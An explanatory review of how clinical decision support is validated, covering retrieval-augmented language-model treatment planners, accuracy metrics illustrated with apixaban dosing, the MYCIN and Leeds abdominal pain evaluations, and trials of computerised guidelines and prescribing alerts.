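# Validating retrieval-based AI advice in medicine: what clinical decision support has taught

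## Clinical decision support, retrieval and the meaning of validation

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice on diagnosis or treatment. Researchers wrote the first such programs in the 1970s, but many never spread beyond universities because they were slow to use and poorly connected to other hospital systems. Today the software often runs inside the electronic health record, the database that holds a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions. About 40% of US hospitals had advanced decision support by 2017, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020). Newer systems use a language model that looks up guidelines and drafts advice with citations. Clinicians already use commercial products of this kind, such as OpenEvidence.

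Validation means finding out whether the advice is good enough to act on. The word covers several tests, and a system can pass one and fail another. A program may recommend the right dose in a laboratory test but the wrong one in a hospital that stores its data differently, or it may recommend correct doses that doctors ignore.

### The main kinds of decision support

One patient can illustrate all of them. She is 82, weighs 58 kg and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. Her doctor wants to prevent a stroke with apixaban, a drug that slows clotting. Too much can cause serious bleeding, and too little leaves her at risk of a stroke. Her blood creatinine, which rises as the kidneys fail, is normal at 1.0 mg/dL, and she takes no drugs that interact with apixaban.

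The simplest decision support is an if-then rule. For example, if a doctor orders both apixaban and ketoconazole, an antifungal that raises the level of apixaban in the blood, a warning appears on the screen. Such alerts are among the most widespread forms of decision support. Their best-known harm is alert fatigue, in which doctors who see too many trivial warnings start to dismiss the important ones as well. A rule also depends on the data that trigger it. Sutton and colleagues describe software that reminded doctors to vaccinate patients whose spleen had been removed. The problem list triggered the reminder, but 71% of the patients whose records mentioned the operation did not have it on that list.

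A risk score combines several facts about a patient into one number. For atrial fibrillation, the usual score, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, adds points for age, sex, heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and earlier stroke. In *Inappropriate non-vitamin K antagonist oral anticoagulants prescriptions*, Jacobs, van Hulst and colleagues (2019) reviewed prescribing at a Dutch hospital and counted women with two or more points as eligible for a drug like apixaban. This patient reaches two points on her age alone. Other scores come from machine-learning models fitted to past patients, and a doctor cannot easily inspect how these models calculate a score.

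Computerised guidelines cover a longer stretch of care, from confirming the diagnosis and calculating the score to checking kidney function, choosing a drug and dose, and scheduling blood tests. Programmers translate the guideline into logic by hand and have to redo the work whenever the guideline changes.

A retrieval-based treatment planner searches the text of the guidelines, and a language model then proposes a course of action for the particular patient. Because nobody has to translate the guidelines into rules, the planner is far easier to extend to new topics, but a tester has no written rules to check one by one.

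### How retrieval-augmented generation works

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. Developers use it because a model's training stops at some date and because models hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that are false or unsupported by the source. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 251 medical studies of the method. Scientific literature was the most commonly searched material (90 studies), followed by clinical guidelines (68), while 34 studies searched patient records.

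*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval system built on guidelines from NICE, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. Software split 300 guidelines, averaging 9,611 words each, along their headings into 10,195 passages. It divided any passage over 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) and merged any under 200. Where the text is split matters because a search can return a dose without its exceptions if a split falls between them.

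Search then runs in two ways. A keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight, which suits drug names. A vector search converts the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, so it can match "blood thinner" to "anticoagulant". Lewis and colleagues merged the two rankings by scoring each passage as the sum of w / (k + rank) over both searches, where w is the weight of a search and k is a constant that reduces the advantage of the top places. For example, with equal weights of 1 and k at 60, a passage that comes second in both searches scores 2/62, or 0.032. A passage that comes first in one and fortieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026, and so ranks lower.

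A slower model then re-ranks the leading passages by reading each one together with the question and scoring how well it answers it. Keyword search alone put the correct passage first for 48.2% of test questions, the best vector search for 71.8%, and the combined search with re-ranking for 81.0%. This last method had the correct passage in its top ten for 99.1% of questions.

The system sends those ten passages to the language model along with the question. It instructs the model to use only the passages, and to reply that it found no relevant guideline if they do not help. Finally, the system attaches citations, which may point to a whole document, a section or an exact quotation.

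The 99.1% needs some care because a language model had written each test question from the passage that the search then had to find, so every question had an answer in the collection. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested a commonly used design on a harder task, with 200 questions from patients and in the style of medical licensing exams, and a mixed collection of medical texts to search. Medical experts judged only 21.8% of the top 16 passages relevant, and for 31% of the questions they judged none of the 16 relevant. With retrieval, the share of fully factual answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. Better search and filtering recovered much of the loss in later tests, but adding retrieval is clearly not enough by itself to improve an answer.

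A treatment planner also has to search the patient's own record. Years of notes may not fit into a single request to the model, so the planner fetches the parts that look relevant and gives the model only those.

### Five ways the plan can fail

Under the current US label for apixaban (Eliquis), summarized in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, most patients with atrial fibrillation take 5 mg twice daily. Patients take 2.5 mg twice daily if they have at least two of these characteristics: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, or creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. The patient qualifies on age and weight, so her dose is 2.5 mg twice daily.

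Suppose the search of her record returns her age and creatinine but not her weight. The planner counts only one criterion and proposes 5 mg twice daily, double the recommended dose, citing the dosing section of the label. The citation is accurate. A doctor who opens it will read that 5 mg is the dose for most patients, but nothing on that page will show that the plan was made without her weight. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a link to the source lets a reader catch an unsupported claim, but to catch a fact that the search missed, the reader would have to read the whole record.

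Weights are also often missing from patient records. Homan, Seeley and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of direct-acting oral anticoagulant (DOAC) prescribing*, examined the records of about 430,000 adults in England on apixaban and similar drugs and found a recorded weight for 72.8% of them. They counted only coded entries, so some of the other weights may be in free-text notes, where a search might or might not find them. A good planner would report that it has no weight and ask for one. A test built from case summaries with every weight filled in doesn't check whether the planner does this.

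The planner may instead fetch the wrong guideline. The Eliquis label also covers the treatment of clots in the legs and lungs, at 10 mg twice daily for a week and 5 mg twice daily after that, and the wording is very close to the passage on atrial fibrillation. The table that Homan and colleagues used is a subtler case. It sets the apixaban dose for atrial fibrillation using only creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys clear creatinine from the blood. The standard formula for a woman is (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine), which for this patient comes to about 40 ml per minute. The table gives 5 mg to anyone at 30 or above, which is the wrong dose for her, even though the table covers the right drug and disease. Guidelines also openly conflict with each other. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026)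 cites an analysis in which only 44 of 124 groups of recommendations on preventing heart disease were consistent.

An out-of-date guideline is harder to notice, because it may do no harm for a while. The April 2025 revision of the Eliquis label changed the sections on children's doses, drug interactions and bleeding, among others, but its list of major changes does not include the adult dosing rule. A planner with the older label would therefore still get this patient's dose right, and a test that scored only her dose would pass it. Adding the new version does not solve the problem if the old one stays in the collection, because a search will tend to rank both highly. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) had five models answer questions about medicines using research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Accuracy fell when closely similar abstracts contradicted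 each other.

Even when the model has the right text and all the facts, it may misapply the rule. If it treats all three criteria as necessary, it recommends 5 mg for the patient. If it treats age alone as sufficient, it recommends 2.5 mg, which is correct by luck. That mistake would show only with a different patient, such as an 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has the same creatinine. Doctors make this error too. Jacobs and colleagues judged 60 of 145 prescriptions for reduced-dose apixaban too low and concluded that prescribers often treat age alone as sufficient.

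In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and the updated text for each. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but fully incorporated the revision in only 77.9%. Full incorporation is a strict standard, and some of the omissions were minor, but in a sample that two clinicians checked, 61 of the 144 incomplete answers were clinically wrong.

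The last failure is a citation that does not support its claim. The cited passage must establish the claim, not just address the same subject. A planner might correctly propose 2.5 mg but cite a passage that only recommends apixaban for atrial fibrillation. Kim and colleagues found a worse example, in which GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety. Quoting a source exactly does not guarantee support. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to back every claim with a verbatim quote from a guideline. Claude-opus-5 provided verbatim quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%, compared with 75.6% for gpt-5.4. Most of the shortfall came from quotes that gave only partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections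 for better quotes, Claude's figure rose to 85.1%, so the sections usually contained support that the original quotes had left out.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the person and the decision at hand. In the plan with the missing weight, the source exists and supports the claim but is not adequate for the patient.

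### Measuring whether the output is right

Doctors' own decisions about this rule are a worked example. *Apixaban Dose in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation and Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports the doses of 2,290 patients in AUGUSTUS, a trial in people with atrial fibrillation who also had acute heart disease or a procedure to open a heart artery.

| Dose received | Met the criteria for reduction | Did not meet them | Total |
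|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg twice daily | 90 | 139 | 229 |
| 5 mg twice daily | 8 | 2,053 | 2,061 |
| Total | 98 | 2,192 | 2,290 |

If choosing the reduced dose counts as a system's positive output, sensitivity is the share of patients needing that dose whom the system catches, 90 of 98, or 91.8%. Search engineers call this recall. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it correctly leaves alone, 2,053 of 2,192, or 93.7%. Although both are high, the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive outputs that are correct, is only 39.3% (90 of 229). So few patients needed the reduced dose that a small error rate among the rest produced more incorrect reduced doses than correct ones.

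Concordance is the share of cases in which a system's advice agrees with that of a chosen group of experts. The AUGUSTUS doctors would score 93.6% against experts who followed the label exactly. A program that gave every patient 5 mg would score 95.7%, yet it would give the wrong dose to all 98 patients who qualified for a reduced one. The choice of experts also matters. In a Korean study, *Clinical characteristics of apixaban prescription in AF patients with single dose-reduction criterion*, 58.3% of the 593 patients who met only the age criterion were wrongly on the reduced dose. A system that agreed perfectly with their doctors would repeat the error.

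External validation is a test on patients and sites that played no part in building the system. One reason to insist on it is arithmetical, since positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In AUGUSTUS, 4.3% of patients met the criteria. In a clinic for frail older people where 40% met them, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 91%.

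### From a right answer to a healthier patient

Validation can mean checking whether the output is right, whether it stays right at a new site, what clinicians do with it, or whether patients do better. Medical retrieval research has mostly examined the output, and only some aspects of it. Of the 251 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 24 addressed safety and 7 examined bias.

A system that gives correct output at one hospital may not do so at another, partly because prevalence differs and partly because hospitals record data differently. One hospital may keep weights in a coded field and another in nurses' notes, so a planner that always finds the weight at the first may rarely find it at the second. Roberts and colleagues warn that results on the few public collections of patient records may not carry over to other institutions, but they consider a full retrieval test at every hospital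 infeasible. They suggest combining human and automated checking instead.

Suppose the planner reliably proposes 2.5 mg at every site. The doctor may have already meant to prescribe 2.5 mg, so the advice changes nothing, or may dismiss it along with the day's other alerts. Doctors may also accept wrong doses as readily as right ones, a tendency called automation bias that researchers have studied in separate experiments. Scoring the planner's output doesn't measure any of this. That requires a study of clinicians at work, which measures a process outcome, a change in what they do or record.

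A patient outcome is a change in what happens to patients, such as fewer strokes or fewer serious bleeds. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* sets out the usual reasoning that better decisions should improve practitioners' performance, which in turn should benefit patients. Trials can test both assumptions. For this family of drugs, the evidence points in the expected direction but is not conclusive. Homan and colleagues cite a review of 75 studies that linked overdosing to more deaths and worse bleeding, and underdosing of apixaban to a nearly fivefold risk of stroke. But doctors may well choose low doses for frailer patients, who would do worse on any dose. Jacobs and colleagues cite a smaller Korean study of a related drug, dabigatran, in which patients on a lower dose than the guideline advised did about as well as those on the full dose.

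Even a real benefit can be hard to detect. In AUGUSTUS, a flawless planner would have changed the dose of 147 of 2,290 patients, about one in sixteen. If doctors had accepted half of its corrections, the dose would have changed for one in thirty-one, and the patients whose treatment stayed the same would have diluted any effect on strokes or bleeding.

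## MYCIN and the Leeds abdominal pain program: blinded judges and a trial across hospitals

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It was first designed for bacteria in the blood and later extended to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat both before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they choose drugs that work against several likely ones.

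### How MYCIN chose a drug

By 1978 MYCIN had about 500 if-then rules, which the team wrote with specialists in infectious disease. Most rules had a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that measured how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. Shortliffe explains one of these rules in *Details of the Consultation System*. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

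Suppose the stain is certain (1.0), the shape fairly clear (0.8) and the need for oxygen less so (0.6). MYCIN took the lowest of the three, 0.6, as its confidence in the conditions and multiplied it by the rule's own strength of 0.8, which gives 0.48. Had any condition scored 0.2 or less, MYCIN would not have applied the rule. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, MYCIN combined them as X + Y(1 − X). A second rule with a strength of 0.3 would raise 0.48 to 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.52, or about 0.64.

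MYCIN reasoned backwards from its goal. To choose a treatment, it had to identify the organism, so it looked up every rule that could do so and asked the doctor for the facts those rules required. According to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, a doctor could type WHY at any question to see the rule behind it.

Other rules chose drugs for the suspected organisms. For the bacterium *Bacteroides*, one rule scored clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99 and erythromycin at 0.57. Another ruled out clindamycin and erythromycin if the patient had meningitis, which left chloramphenicol as the top choice. In a sample consultation that van Melle reproduces, MYCIN identified four possible organisms, determined that gentamicin covered them all, and calculated the dose from the patient's weight.

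The exact certainty factors mattered little. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the MYCIN team, describes a test in which two team members reran ten meningitis cases with cruder numbers. Rounding every factor to 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 changed the list of suspected organisms in five cases but the treatment in only one. Allowing only 0, 0.5 and 1 changed the list in nine cases and the treatment in three. One antibiotic often covers many organisms, so a program can recommend a suitable drug even when its list of suspected organisms is wrong.

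### Judging advice that has no single correct answer

The MYCIN team asked specialists whether they found the program's advice acceptable. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the same book, explains why the team did not instead check whether the recommended drugs covered the organism the laboratory later identified. The organism might be a rare one that no expert would have suspected, and a doctor who prescribes enough antibiotics will cover almost anything. Patient recovery is also a poor test, since some patients die on the best treatment and others recover on the wrong one.

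MYCIN's first two evaluations each covered 15 patients with blood infections, and approval was about 75% both times. The reviewers knew that a computer had produced the advice, and they seem to have judged it by different, perhaps stricter, standards than they would apply to a colleague. One objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The team had wanted 90% approval before doctors used the program on patients, but did not know what score a human specialist would get.

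*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited version of a 1979 JAMA article by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a third evaluation that dealt with both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital and summarized each up to the point where treatment began. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each proposed a treatment plan from these summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth plan for each case.

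Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then gave their own recommendation for each case. They rated each of the ten plans as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The plans came in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that a computer had written any of them.

| Source of the plan | Ratings of acceptable, out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the plan, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
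|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (range) | 34–50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, but it beat the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. We can fairly conclude that it did about as well as the specialists, whose average was 55.5%. The student's low score shows that the judges could tell weak plans from strong ones.

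The last column shows why the team did not judge treatment by the organism alone. The doctors who treated these patients never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues add that overprescribing is not always wrong, since a doctor can stop the extra drugs once the laboratory results arrive.

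The judges often disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four judges had chosen the same drug, but the other four rejected it because they wanted to give chloramphenicol as well until the laboratory had identified the organism. *The Problem of Evaluation* later reported that two judges agreed on whether a plan was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. The judges accepted the plan in 428 of their 800 ratings, and two judges accepting plans at random at that rate would have agreed about 50% of the time. For 53 of the 100 plans, there was no two-thirds majority for or against.

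Some judges also contradicted themselves. In 15 ratings they rejected a plan identical to their own recommendation, and in 22 they gave different marks to identical treatments. The forms may have contributed, since they showed doses even though the judges were supposed to rate only the choice of drug.

When the analysts scored each judge's recommendations against the other judges' opinions, the average was about 70%. That figure may be slightly high, because a judge could look at the ten plans before settling on a recommendation. Even so, MYCIN's 65% was close to what leading specialists could achieve, and the original target of 90% looks unrealistic. Agreement with experts later became a selling point for commercial systems such as Watson for Oncology, but a concordance figure means little without the score other experts would get on the same cases.

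### Why MYCIN never entered routine use

The MYCIN evaluation began with a finished summary of each patient, so it did not test whether busy doctors would enter the facts, or enter them correctly. The team had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and largely stopped work on the medical rules in 1977 and 1978.

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's retrospective, gives several reasons why the program did not come into clinical use. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per consultation, though some of those answers were already on other computers in the same building. They could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it. Most would rather have phoned a specialist. The computers that could run MYCIN were expensive, and few hospitals would buy one for advice on two kinds of infection. After the first three years, the team also found funding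 only for its computer science.

The team had assumed that doctors would adopt a program that performed well on a problem they often got wrong. It later called this assumption naive and concluded that "acceptability is different from high performance".

### Bayes' theorem and the painful abdomen

Meanwhile, a group at the University of Leeds that included the surgeon F. T. de Dombal had begun using its program on hospital wards, for patients whose abdominal pain had started within the past week. The doctor's main task with these patients is to pick out those who need an operation, often for appendicitis, from the many whose pain has no apparent cause and settles by itself. An inflamed appendix can burst if surgeons wait too long, but operating too readily means removing healthy ones.

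Where MYCIN used experts' rules, the Leeds program used records of past patients and Bayes' theorem, which gives the amount by which a finding should change the odds of a disease:

odds after the finding = odds before × (frequency of the finding in people with the disease / frequency in people without it)

For example, the group's first large test included 85 patients with appendicitis and 149 with non-specific pain. If these are the only possible diagnoses, the odds of appendicitis before any examination are 85/149, or 0.57, which is a probability of 36%. Suppose that pain shifts to the lower right of the abdomen in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of the others (these frequencies are invented). The shift is four times as common in appendicitis, so finding it multiplies the odds by 4, to 2.28, and raises the probability to 70%. If the patient also has a kind of tenderness found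 in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 30% of those with non-specific pain, the odds rise to 5.32 and the probability to 84%.

The program made this kind of calculation for seven diagnoses and listed their probabilities. Multiplying the ratios treats the findings as independent. If two signs usually appear together, the calculation counts much of the same evidence twice.

The group tested the program on 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit in Leeds during 1971 and published the results in 1972. The program's most probable diagnosis was correct for 279 patients, or 91.8%, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was correct for 242, or 79.6%. Doctors mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis 27 times, and the program made that mistake six times. The comparison put the program at a disadvantage in some ways. It worked from the first findings of a registrar (a surgeon in training),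 while the senior doctor often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The group also counted the program as wrong for eight patients whose illnesses were not on its list.

The doctors did not see the program's answers during this test, so it could not show whether the advice would help them. The test also took place in the group's own unit, so it was still unknown how well the program would work elsewhere.

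### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, addressed both questions. They installed the program in eight English hospitals and compared 4,075 patients seen beforehand with 12,662 seen afterwards. More than 250 doctors took part. The main measure was whether the diagnosis by the first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior, matched the diagnosis at discharge.

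That doctor's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the surgical team's accuracy after tests and consultation rose from 57.9% to 74.2%. Surgeons also performed fewer operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery, most of which removed a healthy appendix. In hospitals that admitted patients through the emergency department, the share of patients with non-specific pain who had such an operation fell from 9.5% (228 of 2,411) to 5.6% (399 of 7,161). Where patients went directly to the surgical wards, it fell from about 25% to 10%. The share of inflamed appendices that had already burst also fell, from 23.7% to 11.5%, so surgeons did not avoid these operations by waiting longer. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, which could easily be due to chance.

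These are patient outcomes, which MYCIN's evaluation did not measure, but the evidence comes from comparing two periods. Adams and colleagues decided against randomizing patients, partly because the system was meant to educate the doctor. They checked that the mix of patients and the rate of arrival were similar in both periods. Other changes in the hospitals could still have contributed to the difference, as could the doctors' knowledge that someone was checking their work.

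### How much of the gain came from the form

The program needed standard data, so doctors had to fill in a structured form covering the patient's history and examination. Having to record where the pain began and whether it has moved may well improve a junior doctor's diagnosis even without a computer. Some doctors also received regular feedback on how often their diagnoses had been right.

In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into four groups to separate the effects of the form, the computer and feedback. One group had only the form, the second had the form and the computer, the third had the form and feedback, and the fourth had all three.

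Initial accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer. So 11.0 of the 19.1 points gained, or 58%, came without any computer advice. Without the form-only group, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the computer. In a statistical analysis of the groups, the form and the computer contributed about equally. Doctors who also had feedback averaged 68% or more at every hospital.

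An earlier study supports the same conclusion. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) followed 1,196 patients in a Leeds emergency department, where doctors filled in a structured sheet and made their diagnosis before the computer produced one. The doctors received regular feedback on their own results and the computer's. Their accuracy in patients with surgical disorders rose from an initial 40%, although they diagnosed each patient without the computer's advice.

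The eight-hospital study also depended on extra staff. Where the design encouraged doctors to consult the computer on the spot, they ran it themselves in 44.5% of cases, and a research assistant ran it in another 29.6%. Nearly a third of the doctors who answered a survey said the system was time-consuming to use when they were busy. A hospital without an assistant would probably have used the system less.

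### What happened when the program moved

The program's own accuracy fell sharply outside the original unit. Across the eight hospitals, its most probable diagnosis was correct in 68.2% of 5,739 cases, compared with 91.8% in 1971. The 68.2% figure excludes patients whose diagnosis seemed too obvious to need a computer, but including them raises it only to just over 70%. Adams and colleagues point out that the early test relied on registrars, while theirs relied on more junior doctors. If a less experienced doctor misses a sign or records one that is not there, the program calculates its diagnosis from the wrong evidence.

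In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Graham Sutton tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was correct in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. He concluded that systems based on Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

Sutton's comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. He compared the program with clinicians, whereas the English study compared clinicians' performance before and after they had the program, the form and the feedback. A program that is less accurate than a doctor can still help by suggesting a diagnosis the doctor had not considered. But his results make it hard to attribute the English improvement to the computer being better at diagnosis than doctors, and they give a hospital little reason to install the software without the form and the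 feedback.

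## Computerised guidelines and prescribing alerts: trials, overrides and faults

MYCIN and the Leeds program both relied on doctors to enter facts about the patient. Software built into the patient record can read many of those facts itself and appear unprompted. Eccles, McColl and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of computerised evidence based guidelines on management of asthma and angina*, tested such a system in 60 general practices in north east England. It covered two long-term conditions, asthma and angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart).

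### A guideline that almost nobody opened

The software ran inside two of the most widely used practice computer systems in the UK. When a doctor opened the record of a patient with asthma, it let the doctor choose a situation, such as a routine review or an acute attack. It then suggested treatment based on the record and asked for missing information. The researchers chose practices likely to use it, where at least half the doctors already viewed records and issued prescriptions on the computer during consultations.

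Eccles and colleagues randomised whole practices, since a doctor who learns something from a guideline with one patient may apply it to the next. Half the practices received the computerised asthma guideline and half the computerised angina guideline, and each group served as the control for the other. Every doctor and nurse also received paper summaries of both guidelines, so the trial measured what the computer added to paper.

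Randomizing practices has a statistical cost, because patients at the same practice tend to receive similar care. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients sampled per practice, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in care that lies between practices. The researchers expected an ICC of 0.05 and sampled 40 patients per condition in each practice, which gives 2.95. The 1,200 or so patients in each group therefore provided as much information as about 407 independently sampled patients, enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adherence to the guideline from 45% to 55%.

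The software had no significant effect on consultation rates, the checks that doctors recorded, their prescribing, or patients' own reports of symptoms and quality of life. Low use may explain this. For much of the study, the median number of times that anyone went past the first screen was zero, according to the usage logs.

The guideline was awkward to use. Doctors could not reach some parts of the record from inside it, and they had to start again if they left it. Patients with asthma often came about something else, such as arthritis or depression. Staff also had little training, because each practice could send only two people to a one-day workshop. *Practice based, longitudinal, qualitative interview study of computerised evidence based guidelines* (2003) adds that the relevance and accuracy of the messages were an issue for general practitioners.

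So few people used the guidelines that the result is almost no evidence of whether the advice was good. A pilot in a few practices, with the same usage log, would probably have revealed the low use within weeks.

Clinicians often don't use computerised decision support. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, reviewed studies published since 2000. Average uptake was 34.2%, according to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, and only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake. When a trial without usage figures finds no benefit, readers can't tell whether the advice was poor or doctors never saw it.

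### What the pooled trials found

Other systems did better. Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, reviewed 100 controlled trials. They counted a system as successful if it significantly improved at least half of the outcomes its trial measured.

| Type of system | Trials in which clinicians' performance improved | Trials in which patient outcomes improved |
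|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 4 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Reminders for preventive care | 16 of 21 | 0 of 1 |
| Disease management | 23 of 37 | 5 of 27 |
| Drug dosing and prescribing | 19 of 29 | 2 of 19 |
| All | 62 of 97 (64%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |

Systems that prompted the doctor automatically succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for systems the doctor had to open. The asthma and angina software shows that automatic prompting is not enough, since for its first four months it appeared whenever a doctor opened an eligible patient's record.

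The gap was wider between trials run by a system's own developers, 74% of which succeeded, and trials run by other people, 28% of which did. Garg and colleagues suggest several explanations. Developers may build software that fits their own hospital, promote it with enthusiasm and provide better training and technical support. They may also judge the outcomes too generously or publish only their successes. A benefit that comes from local fit, enthusiasm or support is real but may not carry over to another hospital, while generous judging or selective publication may give the appearance of a benefit that never existed. For a hospital thinking of buying the system, the remedy in either case is an independent test at a site where the developer's staff are not on hand to help.

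In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) used 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients to estimate how much decision support improves care. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received the care that the system recommended. Decision support raised this to about 45%, an average increase of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), or about one more patient in every 17.

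Gains varied widely around the average, and a quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points. Gains were larger in children's care and where few patients had been receiving the recommended care beforehand, but these factors explained almost none of the variation. Systems that made doctors give a reason for declining the advice did 4.8 points better than the rest, and those that let doctors carry out the advice from the same screen did 4.4 points better. These comparisons are between different trials, so other differences between the systems may explain the results.

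Thirty of the trials also reported clinical results, such as the share of patients who reached a target blood pressure or avoided a bleed. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, a review of 55 trials, reported somewhat more favourable results, with patients benefiting in 11 of the 36 trials that assessed patient outcomes. Most of those trials measured indirect signs of health rather than major events such as heart attacks.

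Decision support can be expected to have only small effects on patients' outcomes. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 10% to 7.5%, and decision support gets it to an extra 5.8% of patients. The overall risk then falls by 0.145 percentage points (0.058 × 2.5), from 10% to 9.855%. A trial would need about 670,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even before any correction for randomizing whole practices. For most systems, therefore, the lack of a measured benefit to patients is weak evidence that there was none. Garg and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable at first to require proof only that clinicians perform better, particularly where the recommended care is already an accepted standard.

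### Warnings that doctors learn to dismiss

Prescribing alerts are much simpler than computerised guidelines, and doctors can hardly avoid seeing them. Doctors usually override them, going ahead with the order despite the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 interaction alerts in one hospital, of which doctors overrode 92%. It also lists override rates of 58%, 88% and 95% from early studies and 91% to 96% from recent ones. Alerts can also outnumber orders. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient medication orders in Saudi Arabia.

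A high override rate may mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are poor. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 medication alerts and judged only 7.3% clinically relevant. Alerts can easily have a positive predictive value this low because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose 1% of orders are dangerous, and an alert catches 90% of them but appears on 10% of the safe ones. Among 10,000 orders it gives 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 8.3%.

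A doctor who dismisses all of these warnings unread will be right eleven times out of twelve and will save time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding then becomes a habit. The best remedy is usually to remove false alarms. If the alert in the example appeared on only 1% of safe orders, it would give 99 false warnings, and nearly half of its warnings would be correct.

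*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of the 24,849 remaining alerts, a higher share than in most studies. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 were potentially serious. In 34, the drugs raised the patient's risk of serotonin syndrome, which can be fatal, and in 45 they raised the risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

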